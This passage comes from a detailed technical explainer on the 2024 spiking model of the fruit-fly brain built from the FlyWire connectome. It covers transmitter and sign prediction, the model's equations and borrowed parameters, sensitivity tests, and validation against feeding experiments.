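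Eon's technical post of 10 March 2026 is better evidence. It describes the same 2024 model as having approximately 140,000 neurons, although the published version had 127,400. Either Eon was running the model on the newer release, or it took the total from the FlyWire papers, which the post also cites. The figure excludes a separate visual network that Eon connected to the brain model.

The public code makes the first explanation more likely, because it shows that Eon has run the brain model with version 783 files. However, this code is a benchmark, not the program behind the video. Eon could easily have used a different set of files for the video, especially since both sets work with the same model.

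An exact neuron count from the demonstration would show which release Eon used, since the model has 127,400 neurons with version 630 and about 138,600 with version 783. The choice probably matters little for the feeding shown in the video, because both releases include a fully proofread central brain. It would matter more to anyone trying to reproduce the simulation spike for spike, who would also need to know whether Eon kept the weak connections.

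## Giving each neuron a transmitter and a sign

A simulation must specify whether each synapse excites or inhibits, but the electron-microscope images do not show this directly. Software therefore predicts each neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses, and the 2024 brain model converts the prediction into a sign, +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition. The predictions are correct for about nine in ten of the cell types that researchers have been able to check. The conversion to a sign is less certain, mainly because about a quarter of the brain's neurons appear to release glutamate, which excites some cells and inhibits others.

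### Why the images do not show the sign

The images show the vesicles (small sacs that hold the transmitter), the cleft, and the T-bar, a dark T-shaped structure at the release site. They do not show which transmitter the vesicles hold or which receptors are across the cleft, and the sign depends on both.

In vertebrates, trained observers can often tell the two kinds of synapse apart by the shape of the vesicles or by whether both sides of the synapse look alike. People cannot do this reliably in invertebrates, according to *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein, Bates and colleagues, 2024). Fly researchers instead use genetic tools to make a few neurons glow, test those cells for the molecules that produce a given transmitter, and look for neurons of the same shape in the electron-microscope data. This method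 can take weeks for each cell type and had identified the transmitter for only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 cell types in the central brain.

### Training software on known cells

Eckstein and colleagues used these laboratory results to train a neural network. They collected 356 cell types with known transmitters from 21 earlier studies and located as many as they could in the FAFB images. They assumed that a neuron releases the same transmitter at all its output sites, a rule of thumb known as Dale's law. This let them label thousands of images from one laboratory result. People had marked all 211,564 output sites in the FAFB set.

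For each site, the network receives a cube of image data 640 nanometres on a side, large enough to include the vesicles, T-bar and cleft. It scores each of six transmitters: acetylcholine, GABA, glutamate and the monoamines dopamine, serotonin and octopamine. The researchers used about 70% of the sites for training, 10% to choose the best version of the network and 20% for the final test. They kept all of a neuron's sites in the same group, so the test used only neurons that were new to the network.

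The test set had 40,104 sites from 185 neurons. The network classified 87% of sites correctly, averaged over the six transmitters. The researchers then assigned each neuron with more than 30 test sites the transmitter predicted most often across those sites, and accuracy rose to 94%. Accuracy also stayed high when they trained and tested the network on different brain regions, which suggests that it was not simply relying on a synapse's location in the brain.

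In a broader check of 624 FlyWire cell types with known transmitters, the prediction was correct for 91%. The table shows how much the training data and results differed between transmitters.

| Transmitter | Labelled output sites | Neurons they came from | Known cell types predicted correctly in FlyWire | Sign in the 2024 brain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetylcholine | 153,593 | 587 | 91% | +1 |
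| GABA | 32,836 | 175 | 96% | −1 |
| Dopamine | 9,526 | 83 | 90% | +1 |
| Glutamate | 7,953 | 50 | 91% | −1 |
| Serotonin | 4,732 | 5 | 33% | +1 |
| Octopamine | 2,924 | 6 | 85% | +1 |

To find out which features the network used, the team trained other software to alter real synapse images until the network assigned them to a different transmitter. Comparing the original and altered images suggested several differences between transmitters, which people then measured in 222 real images without knowing the predicted transmitter. Acetylcholine synapses had brighter clefts than GABA or glutamate synapses. Glutamate synapses had larger vesicles than GABA synapses and darker T-bars than acetylcholine synapses. But a simple classifier using three such features scored only 52% on these three transmitters, where guessing would score 33%. The network must therefore also use features that nobody has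 identified yet.

### Which predictions go wrong

The errors must be concentrated in particular neurons, where most sites are wrong in the same way. With 87% of sites correct, a vote among 31 sites would fail for fewer than one in a million neurons if errors at different sites were independent, but the actual failure rate was 6%.

The Kenyon cells of the mushroom body are the largest group of misclassified neurons. Laboratory evidence shows that they release acetylcholine, but the network labels 99.9% of them as dopamine neurons. The same error occurs in the hemibrain. Eckstein and colleagues had left Kenyon cells out of the training data because their synapses look unusual.

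Among 1,586 pairs of matching neurons on the left and right sides of FlyWire, only 40 pairs received different transmitter predictions. Predictions for 95% of 2,626 matched cell types also agreed between FlyWire and the hemibrain. Random image faults are therefore unlikely to cause most errors, but these comparisons cannot detect a mistake that the network makes in every brain.

The signs are probably more accurate than the transmitter labels, because several of the network's errors don't change a neuron's sign. The network most often confuses GABA with glutamate. In one group of about 5,700 optic lobe neurons known to release glutamate, it labelled 61% correctly and 30% as GABA. The 2024 brain model treats both transmitters as inhibitory, so this confusion doesn't affect the signs. The network also probably mistakes roughly 25% of smell-sensing neurons for serotonin neurons. The model treats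 acetylcholine, dopamine and serotonin as excitatory, so neither this error nor the Kenyon cell error changes the signs.

Other errors do change the sign. The network assigns every neuron one of six transmitters, even if the neuron releases a different one. It labels photoreceptors as octopamine neurons, which would make them excitatory in the model, but they mainly release histamine, which inhibits the neurons they contact. Eckstein and colleagues counted 114 such photoreceptors in version 630. The number may be far higher in version 783, because most of the neurons added in that version are photoreceptors. The error matters mainly in simulations that stimulate the eyes.

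Many neurons also release more than one transmitter. The DPM neuron of the mushroom body releases GABA and serotonin, but the network labels it as a dopamine neuron, so the model probably treats it as excitatory. The network also predicts far more monoamine neurons than earlier studies estimated. Even without Kenyon cells and sensory neurons, it predicts 6,052 dopamine, 2,000 serotonin and 289 octopamine neurons, compared with earlier estimates of about 130, 80 and 44 for the fly brain. Eckstein and colleagues suspect that many of the extra cells release another transmitter as well, and they advise users to check the serotonin predictions in the laboratory.

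Comparing a neuron with its relatives can help expose errors in the transmitter predictions. Fly neurons develop in families called hemilineages, and in 88% of the 183 families that Eckstein and colleagues examined, the predictions pointed to a single transmitter. A neuron whose prediction differs from its family's is therefore worth rechecking. The published rule for assigning signs in the 2024 brain model doesn't include this check.

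### From predictions to signed synapse counts

Shiu and colleagues take the output sites that pass FlyWire's cleft-score filter and assign each one its highest-scoring transmitter. If more than half of a neuron's sites are assigned GABA or glutamate, the neuron gets a sign of −1. Otherwise it gets +1. The model applies that sign to every synapse the neuron makes.

In the earlier toy network, neuron B makes five synapses onto C. Suppose B also contacts many neurons outside that network and has 100 output sites in all. One site might score 0.50 for GABA, 0.35 for glutamate and 0.15 for acetylcholine, so it would count as GABA. The full count might be 45 GABA, 17 glutamate, 30 acetylcholine and 8 dopamine. GABA and glutamate together account for 62 sites, so B gets −1 and its five synapses onto C become −5, even if all five are among the 30 acetylcholine sites.

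If A and C are excitatory, the signed synapse counts for the whole toy network look like this:

| Sending neuron | Onto A | Onto B | Onto C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (+1) | 0 | +7 | +2 |
| B (−1) | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| C (+1) | +1 | 0 | 0 |

All the non-zero numbers in a row have the same sign, because the sending neuron determines the sign. The model multiplies every number by the same fitted parameter, the synaptic weight. For version 783, a full table would have about 19 billion cells, and fewer than one in a thousand would contain a connection.

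The 2024 brain model's rule can conflict with the transmitter label that Eckstein and colleagues give a neuron. They label each neuron with its most common predicted transmitter, and mark it as uncertain if the runner-up is less than 10 percentage points behind. For example, they would label a neuron with 42% acetylcholine sites, 30% GABA and 28% glutamate as an acetylcholine neuron, which suggests excitation, but the model would make it inhibitory because GABA and glutamate add up to 58%. The model also has no "uncertain" category, so a neuron with 51% inhibitory sites inhibits its targets just as strongly per synapse as one with 99%.

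False output sites are counted too. When Eckstein and colleagues removed sites in implausible places, such as close to the cell body, the predicted transmitter changed in 4% of neurons. Further proofreading can also change a neuron's result. Each synapse has its own prediction, which Princeton University includes in the connection data for version 783. When a proofreader joins a missing branch to a neuron, the branch's sites are added to the count, so a neuron near the 50% threshold could switch sign between releases.

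Shiu and colleagues report that about 55% of neurons are predicted to release acetylcholine, 24% glutamate, 14% GABA and 7% monoamines. By these figures, roughly 62% of neurons excite their targets and 38% inhibit them. Among the 613 neurons that responded in the model's taste experiments, the mix was 52% acetylcholine, 26% GABA, 17% glutamate and 5% monoamines.

Counting the monoamines as excitatory is a simplification. Dopamine, serotonin and octopamine often change how a neuron responds to its other inputs, which a fixed +1 cannot represent. Shiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model handles monoamine neurons less well than those that release acetylcholine or GABA. Many of the predicted monoamine neurons may also release a fast transmitter. The +1 could still be right for those that release acetylcholine, but it would be wrong for those whose main fast transmitter is GABA, and probably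 for many that release glutamate.

### Does glutamate excite or inhibit?

*Glutamate is an inhibitory neurotransmitter in the Drosophila olfactory system* (Liu and Wilson, 2013) tested glutamate's effect in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell, and found that it inhibits neurons there. About a third of the antennal lobe's local neurons release glutamate. Many researchers had expected it to excite neurons in the fly brain, because it is the main excitatory transmitter in the vertebrate brain and also excites the fly's muscles.

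They recorded the voltage of individual neurons in living flies while applying brief pulses of glutamate. The pulses consistently lowered the voltage, both in projection neurons, which carry smell signals onwards, and in local neurons that release GABA. Picrotoxin, a drug that blocks chloride channels, removed most of the effect, but it also blocks channels that respond to GABA. To identify the channel responsible, the team used genetic tools to suppress GluClα, the gene for a chloride channel that glutamate opens. In projection neurons with the gene suppressed, the response to glutamate almost disappeared, while the response to GABA did not weaken. Glutamate never raised the voltage, even with the inhibitory channel blocked or suppressed.

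Liu and Wilson also tested glutamate released by the fly's own neurons. They gave the glutamate-releasing local neurons a channel that opens in response to ATP, then applied ATP, which has no such effect on ordinary fly neurons. This activated the local neurons, and the projection neurons briefly stopped firing. Projection neurons without GluClα also responded more strongly to odours. These results are strong evidence that glutamate inhibits neurons in this part of the brain.

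Liu and Wilson stimulated single glutamate neurons while recording from single projection neurons, and found no direct effect in any of 65 pairs. When they stimulated GABA neurons, they found a direct effect in 7 of 10 pairs. They suggest that several glutamate neurons must fire together to release enough glutamate to spread to receptors some distance away. The 2024 brain model sends signals only through detected synapses, so it would miss inhibition that spreads this way.

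Evidence from other circuits also suggests that glutamate is inhibitory. The review *The Neurotransmitters Involved in Drosophila Alcohol-Induced Behaviors* cites inhibition through GluClα in the visual system. *A half-center oscillator regulates sleep pressure* reports that a group of sleep-regulating neurons release glutamate and inhibit one another. But Eckstein and colleagues also cite studies in which glutamate excited neurons in the central brain.

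Glutamate can excite or inhibit a neuron because its receptors open different channels. GluClα lets in chloride, which usually inhibits the neuron, while other glutamate receptors let in positive ions, which excite it. Eckstein and colleagues calculated from measurements of gene activity that about 80% of neurons in the central brain make both GluClα and at least one excitatory glutamate receptor. Predicting glutamate's effect at a synapse therefore often requires knowing which receptors are present there and in what proportion, not just which receptor genes the neuron uses.

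A neuron can have opposite effects on two targets. Liu and Wilson describe a smell-sensing neuron in the roundworm *C. elegans* that releases glutamate, which inhibits one target through a chloride channel and excites another through a different receptor. The 2024 brain model cannot represent this because it gives each neuron a single sign.

Eckstein and colleagues give an example from steering. MBON26, a neuron that responds to unpleasant odours, connects to DNa03, a descending neuron that controls turning, both directly and through a neuron predicted to release glutamate. If glutamate only inhibits, they expect the fly to turn towards the side of the brain where MBON26 fires. If it only excites, they expect the fly to turn away from that side, and to turn away more strongly if glutamate excites DNa03 but inhibits MBON26. They favour this last possibility because it would steer the fly away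 from the odour, but they have not tested it. A wrong assumption about glutamate could make a simulated fly turn the wrong way.

Shiu and colleagues tested their assumption by making all the glutamate neurons excitatory and running the model again. Many predictions stayed the same, but two groups of taste neurons no longer suppressed MN9, the motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis. These were the bitter taste neurons and the Ir94e neurons, which respond to low concentrations of salt, among other things. In real flies, activating either group makes the proboscis less likely to extend towards weak sugar water, so the original assumption fits the behaviour better.

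Second, making glutamate excitatory caused more false positives in a screen that activated one cell type at a time. The model wrongly predicted proboscis movement for 16% of the cell types that did not cause it in real flies, compared with 1% when glutamate was inhibitory. This increase is plausible because the change leaves only the GABA neurons, about 14% of the total, as inhibitory.

The test supports treating glutamate as inhibitory in the feeding circuit, at least compared with treating it as excitatory everywhere. It does not rule out that most glutamate connections inhibit and some excite. Shiu and colleagues say that predicting the sign of each glutamate connection across the whole brain is not yet feasible. Eckstein and colleagues think that identifying the receptors at the synapses of a few hundred connected pairs of neurons might be enough to train software to predict the rest.

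## The 2024 brain model: its equations and borrowed parameters

Besides a signed synapse count for each connection, the 2024 brain model needs only two short equations per neuron and eight parameters. These parameters are the same for every neuron, and none comes from the connectome. Shiu and colleagues took seven from earlier models and recordings. They fitted the eighth, the synaptic weight W_syn, so that simulated sugar would drive the motor neuron MN9 to a chosen firing rate.

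### Two equations for each neuron

Two quantities describe the state of a neuron at any moment. One is its voltage, v. The other, g, is a running total of recent synaptic input, which fades within milliseconds. They change over time as follows:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T_m

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here dv/dt and dg/dt are the rates at which v and g change, and V_rest is the resting voltage. The membrane time constant, T_m, sets how slowly the voltage responds, and the synaptic decay time, τ, sets how long input lasts.

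In the upper equation, the voltage moves towards V_rest + g. With no input, g is zero and the voltage leaks back to rest, covering about 63% of the remaining distance in each T_m. Excitatory input makes g positive, which raises the voltage, and inhibitory input makes g negative, which lowers it. In the lower equation, g shrinks by about 63% in each τ. Shiu and colleagues call g a conductance, but it is measured in millivolts and acts more like a current injected into the cell.

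A spike in neuron j reaches every neuron i that it contacts after a fixed delay, and g then jumps:

g_i becomes g_i + w_ji, where w_ji = (signed synapse count from j to i) × W_syn

In the toy network from earlier sections, inhibitory neuron B makes five synapses onto C. Each spike in B therefore lowers C's g by 5 × 0.275 mV, or 1.375 mV.

A neuron fires when its voltage passes the threshold. The voltage then returns to its reset value and g returns to zero, so the neuron loses any input it had built up. Wang and colleagues, who restated the equations for their chip, specify that v and g stay constant during the refractory period. This period lasts 2.2 milliseconds, which limits a neuron to about 450 spikes per second.

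The full model repeats this pair of equations for each of 127,400 neurons. SONATA Extension's *Describing Brian 2 Models with SONATA*, which translates the model into a shared file format, lists 14,687,178 connections between the neurons. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so one simulated second takes 10,000 steps. Simulating one second of sugar stimulation took Shiu and colleagues about five minutes on one processor thread. They ran 30 one-second trials per experiment and averaged the firing rates.

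### Where the values came from

The resting voltage, threshold and membrane time constant come from an earlier 60-neuron simulation of a circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing, described in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model of the Entire Protocerebral Bridge* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017). The delay was measured where nerves meet muscles in fly larvae, as reported in *Bruchpilot and Synaptotagmin collaborate to drive rapid glutamate release and active zone differentiation* (Paul, Pauli and colleagues, 2015). For the refractory period, Shiu and colleagues cite Kakaria and de Bivort together with *Accelerating with FlyBrainLab the discovery of the functional logic of the Drosophila brain* (Lazar, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which describes software for comparing models of fly circuits.

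| Parameter | Value | Source that Shiu and colleagues give | Does the connectome supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed synapse count | Different for each connection | FlyWire's map and transmitter predictions | Yes, except for the rule that turns transmitters into signs |
| Resting voltage, V_rest | −52 mV | Kakaria and de Bivort | No |
| Reset voltage | −52 mV | Kakaria and de Bivort, whose own model differs | No |
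| Threshold | −45 mV | Kakaria and de Bivort | No |
| Membrane time constant, T_m | 20 ms | Kakaria and de Bivort | No |
| Synaptic decay time, τ | 5 ms | A model of smell in fly larvae | No |
| Delay from spike to effect | 1.8 ms | Paul and colleagues | No |
| Refractory period | 2.2 ms | Kakaria and de Bivort; Lazar and colleagues | No |
| Synaptic weight, W_syn | 0.275 mV | Fitted to MN9's response to sugar | No |

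Kakaria and de Bivort chose values for a generic spiking neuron rather than measuring them, and cited Hodgkin and Huxley, whose experiments used the giant axon of the squid. They considered the values consistent with recordings from flies and from the same brain region in other species. The values therefore don't describe any particular type of fly neuron. Their model also worked over a wide range of synapse strengths, and a version without spikes still showed some of the same behaviour, so its success is weak evidence that −52 mV or 20 milliseconds is right.

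Two of the values credited to Kakaria and de Bivort do not match their paper. A spike in their model ends with a dip to −72 mV and lasts 2 milliseconds, whereas Shiu and colleagues reset the voltage to −52 mV and use a refractory period of 2.2 milliseconds.

The membrane time constant is the product of a neuron's capacitance (how much charge its membrane stores per volt) and its resistance (how well the membrane stops charge leaking out). Kakaria and de Bivort assumed 0.002 microfarads and 10 megohms for a neuron with a thousandth of a square centimetre of membrane. Shiu and colleagues give the same values per unit of area, as 2 microfarads per square centimetre and 10 kilohm square centimetres. Both pairs multiply to 20 milliseconds because the area cancels out, and only this product appears in the equations.

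The capacitance is high for a fly neuron. *Morphology and synapse topography optimize linear encoding of synapse numbers in Drosophila looming responsive descending neurons* gives a range of 0.6 to 2.6 microfarads per square centimetre for published models and uses 0.7 and 0.8 for two descending neurons. A time constant of 20 milliseconds is also long compared with the 4.9 milliseconds that *Preserving Neural Function under Extreme Scaling* reports from recordings of HS cells, a group of fly visual neurons.

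Other modellers have chosen different values. In *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a network of about 20,000 neurons from light-microscope images. After reviewing published values, they set the resting voltage to −70 mV, the threshold to −45 mV, the reset to −55 mV and the time constant to 16 milliseconds. A neuron's voltage must rise 25 mV from rest for it to fire in their model, compared with 7 mV in the 2024 brain model. They also gave longer neurons a larger capacitance, whereas the 2024 brain model does not adjust for size.

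The synaptic decay time of 5 milliseconds comes from Jürgensen and colleagues' 2021 model of smell processing in fly larvae. Kakaria and de Bivort also use 5 milliseconds, but as a half-life, the time the current takes to fall by half. In the equations above, a half-life of 5 milliseconds would be a τ of 7.2 milliseconds.

The delay has the clearest experimental origin, although it was measured at synapses onto muscle rather than in the brain. Paul and colleagues stimulated the nerve to a body wall muscle in male larvae and recorded the nerve's spike and the resulting current with the same electrode. In 13 recordings from normal animals, the current began an average of 1.8 milliseconds after the peak of the spike, with a standard deviation of 0.3 milliseconds. They kept the bath at 18°C, and synapses generally work faster at higher temperatures. The 2024 brain model applies this delay to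 every synapse in an adult brain, even though a spike takes longer to reach synapses farther along a branch.

### How many synapses it takes to make a neuron fire

In the equations of Shiu and colleagues, a spike adds W_syn, which is 0.275 mV per synapse, to g and not directly to the voltage. The voltage then moves towards V_rest + g, but g decays four times faster than the voltage responds. Shiu and colleagues describe W_syn as the change in voltage caused by a single synapse, which would mean that 26 synapses acting together could raise a neuron by the 7 mV it needs to fire. Their equations require about six times as many.

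To find the exact effect, suppose that n excitatory synapses act on a resting neuron at the same moment and no other input arrives. Let u be the height of the voltage above rest, v − V_rest, and let t be the time in milliseconds since the input arrived. The equation for g gives

g(t) = n × W_syn × e^(−t/5)

The voltage equation becomes du/dt = (g − u)/20. Solving it with u = 0 at the start gives

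u(t) = (n × W_syn / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The 3 comes from (T_m − τ)/τ, which is 15/5. The voltage peaks when du/dt is zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(3t/20) = 4, so the peak comes at t = 9.2 milliseconds. At that time e^(−t/20) is 0.630 and e^(−t/5) is 0.1575, and therefore

u_peak = n × 0.275 mV × (0.630 − 0.1575)/3 = n × 0.0433 mV

One synapse thus raises the voltage by about 0.0433 mV at most, so a resting neuron needs 162 simultaneous excitatory synapses to close the 7 mV gap and fire. Connections of five or more synapses have an average of 12.6 synapses, so this would take about 13 average connections. In the toy network, A's seven synapses were enough to make B fire because the threshold was only six units. With the model's real values, a spike in A raises B's voltage by only 0.3 mV.

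Fewer synapses can bring a neuron to threshold if they are active repeatedly, because the effects of successive spikes add up. Integrating the voltage equation over time shows that a single spike through one synapse produces equal areas under the curves of u and g, each W_syn × τ, or 1.375 mV-milliseconds. A synapse that carries 100 spikes per second adds this area every 10 milliseconds, so it holds the voltage an average of 0.1375 mV above rest. About 51 such synapses, from one neuron or several, are enough to bring the average to threshold. At 200 spikes per second, about 26 are enough.

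The equations also have no lower limit on the voltage. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the strongest inhibitory connection has 2,405 synapses. A single spike through it would lower a resting neuron's voltage by up to 104 mV, to about −156 mV, far below what inhibition can produce in a living cell.

### Fitting the synaptic weight

Shiu and colleagues chose W_syn so that sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 Hz (100 spikes per second) would make MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They did not take the value from a recording. If W_syn is too small, activity dies out before it reaches MN9. If it is too large, even faint sugar drives MN9 close to its maximum, so its firing rate barely differs between weak and strong stimulation. They cite two earlier studies of sugar taste to support the 80% target but do not explain how it follows from them.

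Simulated sugar activates MN9 partly because the researchers set W_syn to make that happen, so the activation alone is poor evidence that the model works. The model's results about which neurons lie on the route from the sugar neurons to MN9 are a fairer test, because W_syn scales every synapse in the brain equally and cannot strengthen one route relative to another. The results for other tastes and for grooming are also fairer tests.

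The maximum firing rate in this fit also comes from the model rather than from a recording of a fly. Shiu and colleagues say the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. They prefer to look at broad differences between conditions, such as the fall in MN9's firing as bitter stimulation increases.

The fitted value of W_syn depends on the map as well as on the fly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the same neuron model on a map of another female's brain and nerve cord without changing any parameter. Sugar neurons firing at 100 Hz, the rate that Shiu and colleagues had used for the fit, did not make MN9 fire. At 200 Hz, MN9 fired 1.9 times per second. The new map has 35.7 million synapses among 172,433 neurons, or about 207 per neuron, compared with about 391 in version 783 of FlyWire.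 The lower density probably explains at least part of the weaker response, because halving the number of synapses has the same effect as halving W_syn.

The fitted value of W_syn should carry over better between releases of the same map. Wang and colleagues kept it at 0.275 mV with data consistent with version 783.

### Stimulating a silent brain

The researchers make the taste neurons fire using a Poisson process, in which events occur randomly and independently at a chosen average rate. At 100 Hz, each 0.1-millisecond step has a 1% chance of an event, so a one-second trial has about 100 events, give or take 10.

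Each event is strong enough on its own to make the stimulated neuron fire. SONATA Extension lists its strength as 68.75 mV, 250 times W_syn. Even if a program adds this amount to g, as Wang and colleagues' version does, the voltage rises by up to 10.8 mV, well over the 7 mV needed to fire. Stimulated neurons also have no refractory period. All the randomness in the model comes from this input, so repeated trials differ only because the stimulated neurons fire at different times.

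In the sugar experiments, Shiu and colleagues stimulated the taste neurons at rates from 10 to 200 Hz. They usually stimulated only the neurons on the fly's left side, where the reconstructions are more complete. Wang and colleagues put the number of stimulated sugar neurons at about 20.

The other neurons receive no background input, so their baseline firing rate is zero. Even when the sugar neurons fire at 200 Hz, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons fire, fewer than 1%.

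The silent baseline makes results easy to interpret, because every spike can be traced to the neurons that the researchers stimulated. It also avoids the problem of keeping an active network stable. Huang and colleagues, who wanted their model to have ongoing activity at rest, kept it stable by making synapses weaken temporarily with repeated use.

Inhibition has no visible effect on a silent neuron. The neuron's voltage may fall from −52 to −60 mV, but it fires no spikes either way, so the neurons it contacts receive the same input. Inhibition changes the outcome only when excitation reaches the same cell at about the same time. For example, researchers can see bitter taste suppress MN9 only if they also stimulate the sugar neurons.

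The model also cannot simulate a neuron that starts firing when its inhibition stops. Suppose neuron X inhibits neuron Y, which inhibits neuron Z. If Y fires constantly in a living fly, activating X silences Y and allows Z to fire. In the model, Y is already silent, so activating X has no effect on Z. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to perform poorly in circuits with a lot of ongoing inhibition.

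Minnick and colleagues found this limitation across whole regions of their network. They stimulated each region in turn, and stimulating several parts of the central complex, which includes the fly's heading circuit, caused no response in any other region. Inhibitory neurons form between 71% and 100% of the synapses from those parts onto other regions.

They then gave every neuron random background input at an average of 2 Hz, which reversed the effect of a steering neuron called DNa01. Without this input, stimulating the left DNa01 activated the left leg motor neurons more than the right ones. With it, the same stimulation reduced the activity of the left leg motor neurons by 1.91 spikes per second and increased that of the right ones by 0.82. The wiring was the same in both cases, so the background input alone can determine which way a descending neuron appears to steer. The background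 input also weakened the feeding circuit, where MN9's response to sugar fell to 0.35 spikes per second.

### How sensitive the results are to the values

Shiu and colleagues tested how much W_syn matters by raising and lowering it by 30% and repeating 164 simulations for which they had experimental results. By the calculation above, the number of synapses that must be active at once to fire a neuron falls from 162 to about 125 when W_syn is raised, and rises to about 231 when it is lowered. They also tested their assumption that excitatory and inhibitory synapses are equally strong, by raising and lowering the ratio of inhibitory to excitatory strength by 50%.

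| Change | Predictions that agreed with the original model | Predictions that agreed with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91% |
| W_syn lowered by 30% | 90.2% | 85% |
| W_syn raised by 30% | 95% | 88% |
| Inhibition weakened by 50% | 95% | 88% |
| Inhibition strengthened by 50% | 96% | 89% |

These results suggest that most of the predictions do not depend on the exact value of W_syn or on a precise balance between excitation and inhibition. Lowering W_syn had the largest effect, changing about 16 of the 164 predictions and making water-sensing neurons much less able to activate MN9.

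The W_syn test was fairly lenient, though. When Shiu and colleagues changed W_syn, they also adjusted the sensory input to compensate, for example by making the sugar neurons fire faster when synapses were weaker. Also, 106 of the predictions concern whether activating one cell type moves the proboscis. For most cell types it does not, and weaker synapses would not change that answer.

Shiu and colleagues did not vary the resting voltage or threshold, because changing the gap between them has the same effect as changing W_syn. This is correct because the reset voltage equals the resting voltage, so multiplying the gap, W_syn and the stimulation strength by the same factor produces exactly the same spikes. With a gap of 25 mV, as in the model by Huang and colleagues, a W_syn of about 0.98 mV would restore the original behaviour if the reset still matched the resting voltage. Wang and colleagues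 set the resting voltage to 0 mV and the threshold to 7 mV for the same reason. The uncertain origin of the −52 mV resting voltage and −45 mV threshold therefore matters little.

They also left the membrane time constant, the delay and the refractory period unchanged, arguing that these parameters mostly raise or lower overall firing rates and that they had already varied the input rate. They give no separate reason for leaving the synaptic decay time unchanged.

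This argument is less convincing for the membrane time constant. If T_m were 5 milliseconds, close to the value measured in HS cells, a single synapse would raise the voltage by up to 0.101 mV, and about 70 simultaneous synapses, rather than 162, would make a neuron fire. But the number needed for steady input at 100 Hz would stay at about 51, because the average voltage does not depend on T_m. A shorter time constant therefore makes simultaneous spikes more effective relative to steady input, and refitting W_syn could not correct the response to both at once. Circuits that depend on spike timing could behave differently.

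All these checks also changed every neuron or synapse in the same way, whereas real cells differ. Kakaria and de Bivort tested their smaller model more severely by changing the strengths of its eight classes of synapse independently. Changing one class by up to 50% rarely altered how the circuit behaved. When they made large random changes to all eight, only about 1.5% of 24,000 versions still tracked the fly's heading correctly. Shiu and colleagues did not report a comparable test with independent changes to different types of neuron or synapse.

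## How the 2024 model was tested and where it failed

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the 2024 brain model's predictions in living flies, such as whether activating a certain cell type extends the proboscis. The model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding one large screen in which most cell types did nothing. It correctly predicted some results that nobody knew in advance, including the effect of a little-studied group of taste neurons. Its best-understood failures involve two cell types, Phantom and Usnea, which extend the proboscis in flies but not in the model. In March 2026, Eon's chief executive applied a figure of 91% to the behaviour of the company's virtual fly, which the study had not tested.

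### From simulated spikes to a prediction

The researchers stimulated the model's taste neurons and recorded which other neurons fired in response. They also stimulated one cell type at a time to see whether that alone made MN9 fire. To test whether a cell type was necessary, they stimulated the taste neurons, blocked that cell type's output and measured how far MN9's firing fell.

They then turned each result into a yes or a no. A neuron counted as responding if it fired at all, and as necessary for the response to sugar if blocking it cut MN9's firing to 80% of normal or less at any of eight stimulation rates between 50 and 120 Hz.

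The experiments in flies followed the same plan. The researchers bred flies in which only a chosen cell type made a light-sensitive protein. One protein makes neurons fire under red light, and another silences them under green light. In other flies, the chosen neurons made a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters an active cell, so the researchers could see under a microscope whether the neurons responded.

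The researchers set the exact firing rate of a stimulated neuron in the model but do not report how fast the light made real neurons fire. They also compare MN9's firing rate in the model with the share of flies that extend the proboscis. Most of the tests therefore show whether an effect exists and in which direction, but not whether the model gets its size right.

### Sugar

Stimulating the sugar neurons on one side of the model activated MN9 and three other motor neurons of the proboscis. The fitted synaptic weight ensured that MN9 would respond, but the fit did not require the left and right sides to differ. MN9 fired more strongly on the side opposite the stimulated neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2023), in *A leaky integrate-and-fire computational model*, a preprint of the same study, explain that this should bend the proboscis towards the food. Insects do bend it that way when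 they taste sugar with the legs on one side.

The researchers next looked at ten cell types that earlier experiments had linked to feeding. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2022) had mapped a pathway with three layers of neurons between the taste neurons and the motor neurons of the proboscis. The 2024 model correctly predicted that all ten types respond to sugar and that eight can activate MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for flies to extend the proboscis in response to sugar. Three of these five met the model's 20% cutoff, and a fourth had a smaller but statistically significant effect.

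The ten-out-of-ten result is less impressive than it looks. The 2022 study had found this pathway partly by tracing connections in the same brain images, so a model that sends activity along those connections should reach most of it. All ten were also known positives, so this test could not reveal false positives.

The model also yielded new candidate neurons. Among the 200 that responded most strongly to sugar, 47 could activate MN9, and 14 of those were also necessary. Blocking a single neuron had the most effect when the sugar signal was weak, which suggests that a strong signal can reach MN9 by several routes.

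### Activating 106 cell types

For a less selective test, the researchers used a collection of fly strains that give genetic access to 138 cell types in the brain's main feeding region. The 2023 preprint estimates that these cell types make up a third of the region's neurons. Two groups of researchers independently matched the cell types to neurons in FlyWire by shape and kept the 106 they agreed on.

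The researchers exposed ten flies of each strain to red light and watched the proboscis for five seconds, without knowing which strain they were testing. If any fly responded, they tested a second batch and checked whether the flies lifted the largest segment of the proboscis, which MN9 controls. In the model, they stimulated the same cell types at 50 Hz.

| | Segment lifted in flies | Segment not lifted in flies |
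|---|---|---|
| Model predicts that MN9 fires | 10 cell types | 1 cell type |
| Model predicts that MN9 stays silent | 4 cell types | 91 cell types |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 cell types, but a rule that always predicted no movement would have been right for 92. It is more useful to know that the model found 10 of the 14 cell types that move the proboscis, with only one false alarm. The number of false alarms depends on the stimulation rate, and at 200 Hz the model wrongly predicted movement for five more cell types.

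### Bitter taste and the Ir94e neurons

Bitter substances stop flies from extending the proboscis, and the model reproduced this effect. MN9 fired less when the researchers stimulated bitter and sugar neurons together than when they stimulated sugar neurons alone. The model also matched earlier imaging, which had shown that bitter taste acts on the neurons just before the motor neurons.

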